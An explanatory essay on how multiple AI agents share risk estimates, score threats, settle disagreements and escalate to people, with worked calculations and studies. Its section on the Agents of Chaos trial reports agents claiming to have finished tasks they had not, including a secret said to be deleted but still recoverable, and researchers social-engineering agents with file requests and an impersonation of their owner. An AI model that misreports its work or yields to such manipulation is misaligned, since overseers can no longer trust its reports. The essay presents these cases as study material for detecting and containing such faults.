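
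A company also has to choose a single scoring system. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared several established systems for ranking software vulnerabilities, including the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, and EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. It sorted the scores into bins and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa for CVSS and each of the other systems was between −0.01 and 0.01. Averaging one agent's CVSS scores with another's EPSS scores produces a number with no clear meaning.

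### Deriving thresholds from costs

The group's thresholds, 50% for investigating and 80% for cutting off access, follow from four figures. An investigation costs 10 units, mostly in staff time, and averts a loss of 20 if the leak is real. Cutting off access costs 74, because it stops legitimate work, and averts a loss of 100 if the leak is real. With *p* as the probability of a leak, the average net benefits are:

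- doing nothing: 0
- investigating: 20*p* − 10
- cutting off access: 100*p* − 74

Investigating is better than doing nothing when 20*p* is greater than 10, which means when *p* is above 50%. Cutting off access is better than investigating when

100*p* − 74 > 20*p* − 10, so 80*p* > 64, so *p* > 80%.

In general, an agent should switch to the more drastic action when the probability exceeds the extra cost of that action divided by the extra loss it would avert, which is 64/80 here.

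Suppose one agent estimates that cutting off access averts a loss of 150, perhaps because it assumes that the credential opens more records. Its threshold is 64/130, or about 49%. It never investigates, because cutting off access becomes the better choice before investigating becomes worthwhile. The table shows the net benefit of each action at four probabilities.

| Probability of a leak | Investigate | Cut off access, averting 100 | Cut off access, averting 150 |
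|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | −5.2 | −50 | −38 |
| 56% | 1.2 | −18 | 10 |
| 80% | 6 | 6 | 46 |
| 88% | 7.6 | 14 | 58 |

At 56%, this agent cuts off access while the other three investigate, even though all four agree on the evidence and the probability. The agents need to compare their estimates of the loss, because exchanging more evidence about the leak wouldn't help.

When the group counts the login twice, it estimates the probability at 88% and cuts off access, expecting an average gain of 14. At the correct probability of 56%, cutting off access loses 18 on average and investigating gains 1.2, so double counting leaves the group 19.2 units worse off on average. Failing to investigate at 56% would forgo only the 1.2 gain.

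Thresholds can be very sensitive to these inputs. If cutting off access cost 90 instead of 74, the second threshold would be 80/80, or 100%, and the group should never choose cutting off access over an investigation. The losses are also harder to estimate than the costs, because companies rarely see what would have happened if they had not acted. So it makes sense to keep the four figures in the shared store with a source and a date, as agents do with other claims. If new information shows that the averted loss is 150, changing one entry updates every agent's threshold at once. If the agents still disagree about the figure, somebody has to decide between them, as the next section discusses.

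This calculation treats the two actions as alternatives, but in practice the group would cut off access if an investigation confirmed a leak. The loss of 20 that an investigation averts has to include the average benefit of such later steps, minus the losses they cause.

### A risk register from six agents

In *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a system that puts different agents' findings on one scale. They first gave a single model a questionnaire about a company and asked it for a full risk assessment. The sections looked reasonable separately but contradicted one another. For example, the model rated a threat highly likely after describing the relevant weakness as adequately mitigated.

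Their final system divides the work among six agents, which read from and write to a shared record with fixed fields:

1. An intake agent turns the questionnaire into a profile of the company and marks unclear points as unconfirmed.
2. A threat agent selects the few threats that are plausible for this company. At the same time, a control agent assesses whether the company's existing protections would work.
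3. A scoring agent merges the two sets of findings into a risk register, a list that gives each risk a likelihood, an impact and the reasons for both.
4. A recommendation agent proposes remedies.
5. A report agent combines everything and looks for contradictions.

The scoring agent needed more rounds of prompt changes than all the others combined. The threat agent described broad categories of attack, while the control agent described particular settings, and the two were hard to match. In the leaked-credential example, one agent might report "stolen credentials" and the other "the billing account does not require a second login code". The scoring agent has to work out that the lack of a second code makes a theft more harmful, and by how much. Requiring both agents to name the same asset and harm would probably make this easier, though Gupta and colleagues did not test it.

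The recommendation agent gave textbook advice that a small company with no IT staff could not follow. An earlier version of the system had passed each agent only the previous agent's output, so the recommendation agent did not have the company's profile. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by making it re-read the profile before writing anything.

#### How well it worked

Gupta and colleagues tested the system on a health data company with 15 employees. Three certified security professionals assessed the same company independently, taking about 16 hours each. The system took just under 15 minutes. Its severity labels matched the professionals' in 18 of 21 comparisons, and all three mismatches involved medium severity, where the professionals also disagreed most. The paper doesn't measure how often the professionals agreed with one another, so it is hard to know how good 18 out of 21 is. The 21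 comparisons pair each of seven risks with each of the three professionals, but in four of them the professional hadn't flagged the risk, and the paper doesn't explain how it obtained labels for those four.

The system also found 12 of the 13 risks that at least one professional had identified. The paper gives two examples of missed risks, a problem with physical access to a server room and a faulty setting, although the count implies that it missed only one. Neither would show up in a questionnaire. A company that overstates its protections would also get an assessment that is too reassuring, because the agents do not challenge its answers.

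On a smaller computer, all 30 attempts to run the six agents failed. The shared record outgrew the model's 4,096-token context by the third or fourth agent. Gupta and colleagues say the shared record improved quality more than any other change, but they observed this during development and did not run a controlled comparison.

### How much language models vary when they score risk

Agents can use the same scale and still apply it differently. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight language models to score 240 reports of software flaws on the CVSS scale, then compared the results with scores that the vendor and the person who reported the flaw had agreed on. The best combination of model and prompt chose the correct severity level for 49.6% of the reports, compared with 39.2% for always answering "Medium".

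The models differed greatly in how often they used the top level, "Critical". With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B gave that rating to 2 reports and GPT-3.5-turbo gave it to 46, compared with 43 in the agreed scores. No model correctly rated more than one of the 25 "Low" reports. All eight models are now old, so current ones may well score more accurately.

Most of the errors were too high. Every combination of model and prompt overestimated at least 45% of the reports, and one overestimated 91%. Feng and colleagues trace this to three ways of misreading the scale:

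- **Possible harm as actual harm.** A report says that a flaw could lead to an account takeover, and the model scores the takeover as if the report had demonstrated it.
- **Serious damage as wider reach.** CVSS has a separate item for flaws that let an attacker cross into a system under different security control. Models marked it because the damage was severe.
- **Missing information as the worst case.** The report omits a detail, and the model assumes the most dangerous possibility.

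They also point out that one plausible way to cause serious harm is enough to justify a high score, whereas a low score requires evidence that no worse way exists. Reports rarely contain such evidence. An agent that scores a possible leak has the same difficulty, so its scoring form should have an "unknown" option separate from "high" and "low".

In a trial with four reports, Feng and colleagues separated what each report claimed from what it had demonstrated. On one report, this lowered a newer model's score from 6.1 to 4.2, closer to an official rating. But the two published ratings disagreed on three of the four reports, so the correct score was uncertain.

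*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) found errors in the opposite direction. The study gave security scenarios to 50 human experts and five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models consistently rated the risks lower than the experts did. The two studies used different tasks and standards of comparison, and the experts may have rated some risks too high. Together they suggest that a company can't correct its agents by always lowering or raising their scores. It has to compare the scores with known cases from its own work.

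#### Same ranking, different levels

Models can agree about which items are worse and still score them more or less strictly. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) found that three models marking exam answers ranked them very similarly, but some were systematically stricter than others. A shared ranking is enough to decide which alert to examine first, but not to apply a fixed threshold, because a strict agent would cut off access in cases where a lenient one would do nothing.

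Scores from the same model also varied between runs. The most stable of the three models had a reliability coefficient of 0.992 out of 1 for its averaged scores, yet it gave the same answer an identical score only 72% of the time. The changes were usually small, but even a small change can lead to a different action when a risk is close to a threshold.

Repeated runs can produce different lists of risks as well as different scores. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to search the same software for bugs ten times, with identical settings. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, but of the 243 different findings across all runs, only 56 appeared every time. Findings supported by several judgments within one run appeared in all ten runs 73% of the time, compared with 16% for those supported by only one. Gupta and colleagues found similar variation with a model specialised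 in security. Three runs on one company, with three threats each, produced between six and nine different threat titles, so in some cases no title appeared twice.

#### Scoring the parts and computing the total

One way to reduce variation is to ask agents for small, well-defined judgments and let software combine them. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a system for payments by AI agents, tested this approach with people. Eight raters assessed 25 threats by answering 21 detailed items about each one, and a fixed procedure calculated a severity level from each rater's answers. Pairs of raters got the same level 92% of the time. That figure includes agreement by chance, and no comparison group chose levels directly, so it is unclear how much the detailed items helped.

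Computing the total in software removes arithmetic errors. Feng and colleagues describe a case in which two models gave a score of 9.8 for eight CVSS values that produce 10.0 under the official formula.

The individual judgments still have to be accurate. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) tested models on more than 31,000 vulnerabilities and found that performance varied by model and item. According to Feng and colleagues, GPT-5 was right on about 79% of items on average. If errors on the eight items were independent, it would get all eight right about 15% of the time. The figure may be higher because errors probably cluster in difficult cases. Even so, high accuracy on each item doesn't guarantee an accurate total.

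### When acceptable risks add up

Suppose twenty agents each plan a change to the company's service, and each change has a 3% chance of causing an outage. If the company accepts any change with a risk below 5%, every agent may go ahead. But if the changes are independent, the chance of at least one outage is

1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46%.

No agent has made a mistake or broken a rule. The rule applies to single actions, while the company cares about the whole day.

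The total risk depends on how the individual risks are related. If the twenty changes can fail only together, from the same hidden fault, the chance of any outage is still 3%, but an outage would involve all twenty. The average number of failed changes is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 however the risks are related. Twenty small, separate outages may be easier to repair than one that affects everything, so a company should estimate both the chance of any failure and the size of the worst one.

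According to NIST, the overall impact of separate risks is usually no greater than the worst impact of any one of them. It can be greater when several risks materialise together or the same one materialises repeatedly, so NIST advises organisations to consider whether one event makes another more or less likely.

A company can limit the combined risk of its agents' actions with a shared risk budget. If it wants at most a 10% chance of an outage from twenty independent changes, each change can have a risk of about 0.5%. It can be more flexible by keeping the remaining budget in the shared store and having each agent reserve part of it before acting. A version check on the budget entry stops two agents from reserving the same part of the budget.

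### Matching separate choices to the best joint choice

A budget limits the total risk but doesn't ensure that the agents choose the best combination of actions. *RiskQ* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) defines a condition under which agents can choose separately and still arrive at the best combination. The agents are programs that learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards. All agents in a team share one reward, but each acts on its own observations.

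The team judges uncertain outcomes with a risk measure, ψ. One example is value at risk, a chosen percentile of the possible rewards. At the 5% level, it is the reward that the team will reach or exceed about 95% of the time. Another is conditional value at risk, which at the same level is the average reward in the worst 5% of cases. A team that uses either measure at this level gives more weight to bad outcomes than a team that only maximises its average reward.

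Let *Z*(*u*₁, …, *uₙ*) be the range of possible team rewards, with their probabilities, when the agents take actions *u*₁ to *uₙ*. Let *Zᵢ*(*uᵢ*) be the distribution that agent *i* uses to compare its own actions. The condition is

argmax ψ[*Z*(*u*₁, …, *uₙ*)] = (argmax ψ[*Z*₁(*u*₁)], …, argmax ψ[*Zₙ*(*uₙ*)]),

where "argmax" means the choice that gives the highest value. The left side is the best joint choice, and the right side is what the agents do when each picks its own best action. Shen and colleagues call this the risk-sensitive individual-global-max principle, or RIGM.

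#### Why the condition can fail

Suppose two agents can each make a change quickly or slowly. A quick change gains 1 unit but has a 3% chance of causing an outage that loses 100 units. A slow change gains nothing and is safe. The agents use value at risk at the 5% level.

One agent's quick change has a 3% chance of causing an outage, which is too low to affect the measure, so a quick change scores 1 and a slow one scores 0. Both agents therefore choose the quick change. Together they have a 1 − 0.97² = 5.9% chance of at least one outage, which is above 5%, so the joint score is 2 − 100 = −98. If only one agent makes a quick change, the joint score is 1. The best joint choice is therefore one quick change and one slow one, but the agents don't reach it by choosing separately.

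With most risk measures, a team's risk is not the sum of its agents' risks. For example, the median of a sum usually differs from the sum of the medians. Shen and colleagues prove that several earlier methods for training teams can fail to meet the condition for this reason, including methods that work when agents maximise only their average reward.

#### How RiskQ meets it

RiskQ, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, builds the team's distribution from percentiles. For each percentile ω, it sets the team's value θ(ω) to a weighted sum of the agents' values at the same percentile:

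θ(ω) = *k*₁θ₁(ω) + … + *kₙ*θ*ₙ*(ω), with no weight *kᵢ* below zero.

Each agent's action affects only its own term. Since no weight is negative, an agent that improves its own term never lowers the total, so the total is best when each agent makes its own best choice. This holds for value at risk and for a broad family of measures that includes conditional value at risk. During training, the system adjusts the weights and the agents' distributions to fit the team's rewards.

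The method guarantees that the agents' choices match the best choice in the team's model, but that model may be wrong. A sum of separate terms can't represent the example with two changes, where a quick change is good if the other agent is slow but very bad if the other agent is also quick. Shen and colleagues tried more flexible versions in two scenarios of the computer game StarCraft II, and these did worse than the original, so the restriction seems to have done little harm there. It could matter much more for the twenty changes, because how many others go ahead affects whether one more is acceptable.

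In tests, RiskQ performed best in a game where two agents had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, and in one where a car had to follow another without crashing. It was also among the best methods in most of the StarCraft scenarios.

Shen and colleagues then gave about half of the agents a different risk measure from the rest. They tried risk-seeking, neutral and cautious measures, and the team performed poorly each time. So making half of a team more cautious can make the whole team perform worse. These agents were small networks trained on games, so the result may not apply directly to language models. But it suggests that a company should specify how its agents weigh rare, severe losses, as well as giving them the same probabilities and cost figures.

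## Finding and settling disagreements between agents

Agents with the same scales and cost figures will still sometimes disagree. In the leaked-credential example, the login agent may put the probability of a leak at 56% while the operations agent puts it at 17%. One agent may have an old copy of the estimate, lack a finding, start from a different prior or have a fault. These causes need different remedies, so it helps to find the cause before choosing between the estimates. If there is no time to find it, or if evidence can't settle the matter, the group needs a decision rule set in advance.

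### Tracing the cause

A coordinator can work through five checks in order. Because a gap between estimates can have more than one cause, it recalculates them after each correction. It stops when the estimates agree within the tolerance and lead to compatible actions.

| Check | Sign in the logs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version of the store | The agents last read different versions of the estimate, such as 7 and 8 | The agent with the older version reads the store again and repeats its assessment |
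| 2. Evidence | One agent's list of findings lacks an entry, includes a repeat or gives a finding a different likelihood ratio | Send the missing entry, remove the repeat, or return to the records behind the ratio |
| 3. Prior | The estimates differed before any finding arrived, and the odds still differ by the same factor | Store one prior with its source and date |
| 4. Scale and threshold | The probabilities match, but the labels, time spans, loss figures or actions differ | Convert everything to the same units, and ask whoever is responsible for the loss figure to settle it |
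| 5. Fault or dishonesty | The agent's answer doesn't follow from its inputs, or a log line it cites doesn't exist | Suspend its power to act, have another program read its sources, and withdraw the claims that depend on it |

Software can make the first check by comparing two numbers, which catches stale reads. For the next two checks, dividing one agent's odds by the other's often gives a clue. An estimate of 56% means odds of 24 to 19, and 17% means 4 to 19, so they differ by a factor of 6. The strange login has a likelihood ratio of 6, so the operations agent has probably not counted it. An estimate of 88% has odds 6 times higher than 56%, which suggests that somebody counted the login twice. A factor of 5.2 matches the ratio between the odds for a prior of 5% and those for a prior of 1%, and it matches neither finding, so the agents may have started from different priors.

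If two priors seem equally credible, the coordinator should average them before applying the findings. Averaging 5% and 1% gives 3%, and the two findings raise this to 43%. Averaging the final estimates of 56% and 20% gives only 38%, which is too low because it doesn't account for the findings being more likely if the higher prior is right.

If two agents disagree about whether cutting off access averts a loss of 100 or 150 units, their thresholds for that action are 80% and 49%, so the dispute affects the decision only when the estimated probability is between the two. In that case, somebody responsible for the billing service should choose the loss figure. Until then, the coordinator can use the average, 125, which gives a threshold of 61%. A probability of 56% is below that threshold, so the group investigates instead of cutting off access.

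The coordinator should rule out other explanations for a disagreement before suspecting a faulty agent, because an agent with an unusual estimate may be the only one that has read the decisive log. If the coordinator dismisses that agent's report as an error, the group loses the evidence. The coordinator can test for a fault by running the agent again several times on the same inputs. Some variation is normal, so a single different answer is weak evidence of a fault.

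A better test is to compare an agent's reports with the actual state of the system. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts, chat channels and control of their own virtual machines. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. For example, one agent claimed to have deleted a secret by resetting an email account, but the data was still easy to recover.

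A mistake and a lie can look the same in a log. Dishonesty is more likely if the errors consistently favour one outcome, or if an agent gives a different answer when asked privately. In either case, the agent should lose permission to take irreversible actions as soon as the fifth check begins. Its evidence can stay in the store, marked as disputed, until another program has read the source.

### Two agents that compared notes

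In the same trial, two agents, Doug and Mira, found a disagreement and settled it. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. A researcher who was not their owner wrote to each separately and asked it to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied.

Their owner, Andy, then reminded them to check their emails and handle all replies. Each agent posted a summary of its recent activity in a shared chat channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher had made the same requests of both agents. She had begun with an ordinary research conversation, then asked the agents to list files, and then to move files. Doug called this social engineering, which means manipulating someone into giving access or information.

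Mira replied that it had given more weight to the research context, and asked Andy whether it should be more like Doug. After several exchanges, Mira said it would stop complying with the researcher's requests about files. Shapira and colleagues count this as two agents sharing signals of risk and agreeing on a more cautious policy.

Humans prompted much of this. The researcher made the requests, Andy's reminder led to the summaries, and the research team had given the agents a common channel. But nobody told the agents to compare their decisions or adopt a common policy. Two copies of one model had reached opposite decisions, probably because their earlier conversations differed. It was not clear that the researcher had approached both until they compared notes. A coordinator could routinely prompt this comparison by asking agents to post summaries of the requests they have accepted and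 refused.

The case is a single exchange between two agents, with no comparison group. It doesn't show how often agents would notice such a difference, or whether Mira later kept to the policy. Another agent in the trial, running on a different model, said more than a dozen times that it was done responding but kept replying. It's also unclear whether the cautious policy was correct, since the person asking was a researcher in the study.

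In another case, Doug and Mira agreed for a poor reason. A researcher emailed both agents, claimed to be Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly disbelieved this, but they checked by messaging the Discord account, whose user claimed to still be Andy. An impostor would have given the same reply, so the reply had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have changed either agent's estimate. Mira then treated Doug's matching conclusion as useful redundancy, although both relied on the same check. A coordinator should therefore examine the evidence behind an agreement before it closes a dispute.

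### When there is no time to find the cause

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots, and the other was a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their computers coordinate to advise one crew to climb and the other to descend.

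BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official report by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller instructs the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend; the Tupolev is just starting its descent |
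| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports a TCAS descent by radio, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev crew to climb faster; the aircraft is still descending |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

All 71 people died. In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no official role on the flight had twice pointed out that the advice was to climb. The first time, the pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down", referring to the controller.

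The controller did not know about the TCAS advice because his equipment did not display it. He depended on the crews to report it by radio, and the Boeing crew did so 23 seconds after the advice, partly because the frequency was busy. Both pilots spoke at once, so the beginning of the report was unintelligible, and the rest came during a call from a third aircraft on another frequency. The controller was working alone at two stations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had also disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe had noticed the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone.

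The rules did not make clear whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS when the two conflicted. The Tupolev operator's manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. Under international training guidance from 1997, pilots were to follow TCAS, but the international operating procedures let them use their own judgment. BFU lists the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev's descent against TCAS advice as immediate causes, and the incomplete and partly contradictory rules and the night staffing as systemic causes.

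#### The rule that changed

The following month, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sent governments a letter titled *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002). It asked them to ensure that crews followed the system's advice even when it contradicted a controller's instruction. The letter also cited a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, so the danger had been known before Überlingen.

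A revised procedure in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* took effect in 2003. Pilots must follow the advice even if it conflicts with an air traffic control instruction, must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction, and must notify the controller as soon as they can. They may depart from the advice if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about stalling, wind shear or nearby ground take precedence. The procedure also kept a general clause letting pilots use their best judgment. In 2004, the BFU was still asking for clearer and more uniform rules.

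Controllers have a matching duty under UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of the rule. After a pilot reports such advice, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. BFU also recommended developing a way to send the advice to controllers automatically, so they would not have to depend on a radio report.

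At Überlingen, the Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. Giving TCAS precedence makes sense because it coordinates its advice to both crews, while the controller's instruction reached only one.

Agents can face a similar conflict if a guard program blocks exports from the billing account just as the coordinator, working from an older estimate, orders the operations agent to restore full access. The company could decide in advance that the block stands, that the guard reports it at once, and that the coordinator issues no contrary order until the guard reports that the danger has passed. The guard should take precedence only for a few urgent actions. Guard programs also need to coordinate with one another, as TCAS units do. Otherwise, one might disable the old key while another disables the new one, and the service would go down.

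### Ways to decide

When the group has more time, it can choose between several methods.

| Method | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's ruling | Agents hold different evidence that some program has to combine | An error by the coordinator reaches everyone |
| Majority vote | Agents have judged the same evidence separately | The majority can outvote the one agent with the decisive fact |
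| Single-agent veto | Only one agent can detect the danger, or a missed danger is extremely costly | Many false alarms, and one faulty agent can stop all work |
| Pause and escalation to a person | The action is hard to undo and waiting does little harm | Delay, and too many requests for the person to handle |

Voting fails in the leaked-credential example. On their own evidence, the four agents estimate 24%, 17%, 5% and 5%, so they all vote against an investigation, although the combined evidence gives 56%. No agent has enough evidence by itself to use a veto either, so the coordinator has to combine the findings.

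Votes are more useful when several agents judge the same evidence. Suppose five agents each miss 20% of real dangers and raise a false alarm in 5% of safe cases, and their errors are independent. With a single-agent veto, one alarm is enough to stop an action. The group misses a danger only if all five agents miss it, and it raises a false alarm if any of them does:

- misses: 0.2⁵ = 0.03%
- false alarms: 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

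With a majority vote, the group misses a danger if at least three agents miss it:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%.

The same calculation with 0.05 and 0.95 in place of 0.2 and 0.8 gives a false alarm rate of 0.12%.

If the group checks 100 safe accounts a day, the veto produces about 23 false alarms daily, and the majority vote produces about one every nine days. Requiring two alarms is a useful compromise that misses 0.67% of dangerous cases and flags 2.3% of safe ones. If 5% of cases are dangerous, requiring two alarms is the best of these three rules when a missed danger is between about 8 and 600 times as bad as a false alarm. A majority vote is better below that range, and a single veto is better above it.

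A veto is justified only when missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, because agents that raise no alarm also provide evidence. If one agent raises an alarm and four equally good agents find nothing, the probability of danger falls from 5% to 0.17%. But the four agents' silence isn't evidence if they could not have seen the danger. A veto therefore makes more sense for an agent with its own log than for one of five agents that read the same log.

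#### What correlated errors do

In a simple model of correlated errors, all five agents share one judgment in some cases and judge independently in the rest. The fraction of cases with a shared judgment equals the correlation between any two agents' errors. Each cell of the table gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate.

| Alarms required | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
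|---|---|---|---|
| One (single-agent veto) | 0.03%, 23% | 10%, 14% | 18%, 6.8% |
| Two | 0.67%, 2.3% | 10%, 3.6% | 18%, 4.7% |
| Three (majority vote) | 5.8%, 0.12% | 13%, 2.6% | 19%, 4.5% |

At a correlation of 0.9, all three rules perform almost like a single agent, which misses 20% of dangers and has a 5% false alarm rate. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured a correlation of about this size between numerical estimates from copies of the same model. As the correlation increases, the veto raises fewer false alarms, because the agents raise them together, but it loses most of its advantage over a single agent in catching dangers. Even at 0.5, its miss rate is about 300 times the rate for independent errors. A company that calculates its miss rate as if the agents were independent will therefore greatly underestimate it.

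### When votes on linked questions contradict each other

A group often has to answer several questions before it can act. Suppose the policy is to cut off access if and only if the key has leaked and it opens customer data. Three agents vote as follows.

| Agent | Has the key leaked? | Does it open customer data? | Cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
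| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group accepts both conditions but rejects the action they require, even though each agent's own votes are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that changing the voting method doesn't fully solve it. Any method that has to answer every question, and treats all agents alike and all questions alike, will produce contradictory answers for some combinations of votes, even when every agent is consistent.

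The problem matters in practice when programs use different parts of the result. If the operations agent acts on the final vote, it leaves access open. If a reporting agent reads the first two votes, it may tell customers that their data is at risk and that the company has cut off access.

A group can avoid this by voting only on the conditions and letting software derive the action, or by voting only on the action. Suppose each agent is right about each condition 80% of the time, with independent errors. The choice affects how often the group cuts off access:

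| True situation | Vote on conditions | Vote on action |
|---|---|---|
| Key leaked and opens customer data | 80% | 70% |
| Only one condition is true | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Neither condition is true | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the conditions catches more real dangers but raises slightly more false alarms. It also gives a reason for the action that a person can check. Looking up what the key opens would probably be even better for the three agents above, since the system's permission records should contain the answer.

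### Escalating to a person

Some disputes need a person to settle them because they concern values or responsibility, such as how much harm to customers the company will risk to avoid an outage. Others need a person because the action is hard to undo and the agents have no more evidence to consider.

Waiting for a person to settle a dispute also reduces the expected gain. In the dispute about whether cutting off access averts a loss of 100 or 150 units, assume that both figures are equally likely to be right. At a 56% probability of a leak, investigating at once gains 1.2 units on average. If a person could give the right figure immediately, the average gain would be 5.6 units, because the group would cut off access if the figure was 150 and investigate if it was 100. But if the losses from a leak build up evenly over 24 hours and nobody acts in the meantime, each hour of waiting reduces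 the gain by about 2 units. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the answer arrives within about two hours, before counting the person's time.

A request for a person to settle a disagreement between agents should state the decision needed, both positions, the evidence for each, a deadline, and what the agents will do if nobody replies. A message such as "agents disagree about billing account, please advise" would make the person repeat the whole diagnosis.

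Software should decide when to escalate a disagreement, using written conditions such as "two agents still recommend different actions after the first four checks". Mira had no such condition and still asked its owner for guidance, but Shapira and colleagues found that their agents could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner.

The agents must also send the request through a channel that isn't in dispute. If they disagree about whether a stranger controls the billing account, they should not message that account to ask. Calling a phone number that the company recorded earlier would provide better evidence.

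### Keeping a disagreement on record

Agents can agree on what to do while still disagreeing about the facts. Suppose two agents estimate the probability of a leak at 39% and 72%. They disagree about how strongly the permission change points to a leak, because one thinks an employee's move to a foreign office may explain both findings. Investigating loses about 2 units on average at the lower estimate and gains about 4 at the higher one, so it is worthwhile if both views are equally credible. The investigation may also reveal whether anyone moved office.

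Until then, the store should keep both estimates instead of replacing them with an average. A reader who sees only "55%" can't tell that the estimate depends on one checkable fact. Li and colleagues tested admission rules and found that keeping rival claims can also protect agents that have no other source.

Disagreements are worth keeping when the available evidence can't settle them, when credible sources conflict, or when a minority has given a specific reason that nobody has tested. The record should include each position, its evidence, what would settle the disagreement, the action chosen for now, and a review date. Without a review date, old disputes will accumulate and agents will spend time reading them.

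Other disagreements should be settled. If one agent reports that a key still works and another reports that it doesn't, a program can test the key. While a dispute is open, two agents should not be free to take conflicting actions, such as restoring access and cutting it off.

The store should also keep the estimates of agents that lost a vote or that a person overruled. Once the outcome is known, the company can compare those estimates with it. If the permissions agent was usually right when the others outvoted it, its log should probably count for more than one vote.

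## Testing whether the agents really share a picture

Task success is a poor test of whether agents share a world model. Suppose the four agents count the strange login twice, put the probability of a leak at 88% when it should be 56%, and cut off access. If the credential has leaked, the group passes a test that checks only the outcome. A group with an accurate shared picture can also fail, for example because the tool for cutting off access stops working.

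In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) searched 1,828 records of multi-agent runs for local errors that did not decide the outcome on their own. They found at least one in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. In the successful runs, agents carried 51 of 225 errors forward uncorrected, and agents other than the coordinator repaired another agent's error only four times. A company that checked only results would have missed all of these errors. Many of the errors were failed tool calls or wasted steps, however, so the share of successful runs with a false belief is probably well below 54.3%.

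### Comparing two robots' world models

*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) measured the agents' world models directly. Two simulated robots, each controlled by its own language model, were given household tasks. They started in different rooms, and each kept a private map of the rooms, furniture and objects it had seen. The experimenters could compare the maps with each other and with the simulated house.

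They asked three questions:

- **Do the private models converge?** The measure is the number of things both agents have seen, divided by the number at least one has seen. If one agent has seen eight things and the other six, with four in common, the overlap is 4/10. A second version adds to each agent's set whatever its partner has mentioned, and the difference between the two versions estimates what the messages contributed.
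- **Are messages new to the partner?** The measure is the share of mentioned objects that the sender has seen and the receiver hasn't.
- **Do agents track what the partner knows?** If 20% of what the sender has seen is new to its partner, but 50% of what it mentions is new, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. A score near zero means that the sender might as well have picked objects at random. A negative score means that it mostly mentions things both have seen.

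The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with prompts that asked agents to message sparingly when messages used up a step.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Conflicting actions | Messages per task | Overlap in what agents had seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 | 0.92 |
| Each message uses up a step | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 | 0.67 |
| Messages are free | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 | 0.65 |

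Across three 2024 models, letting the two agents talk, with each message using up a step, cut conflicts by 41 to 93 percentage points but lowered task success by 5 to 37 points. A conflict means that both agents chose the same action on the same target at the same time. Agents that didn't talk did this constantly, which probably helps explain why they had seen nearly the same things. High overlap in what agents have seen can therefore come from duplicated work, so it isn't a good goal in itself.

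Neither agent had seen 60% to 69% of the objects they mentioned, depending on the condition. The agents invented some of these objects and merely expected to find others. Messages made the agents' pictures less alike when these mentions were counted, but increased the overlap by 0.06 to 0.19 when they were excluded. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that these mentions explain why dialogue lowered success. This is plausible, but they did not rerun the tasks with the mentions removed.

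Free messages didn't help agents track what their partners knew. The score for this fell from −0.085 to −0.232, as agents repeated almost identical status updates.

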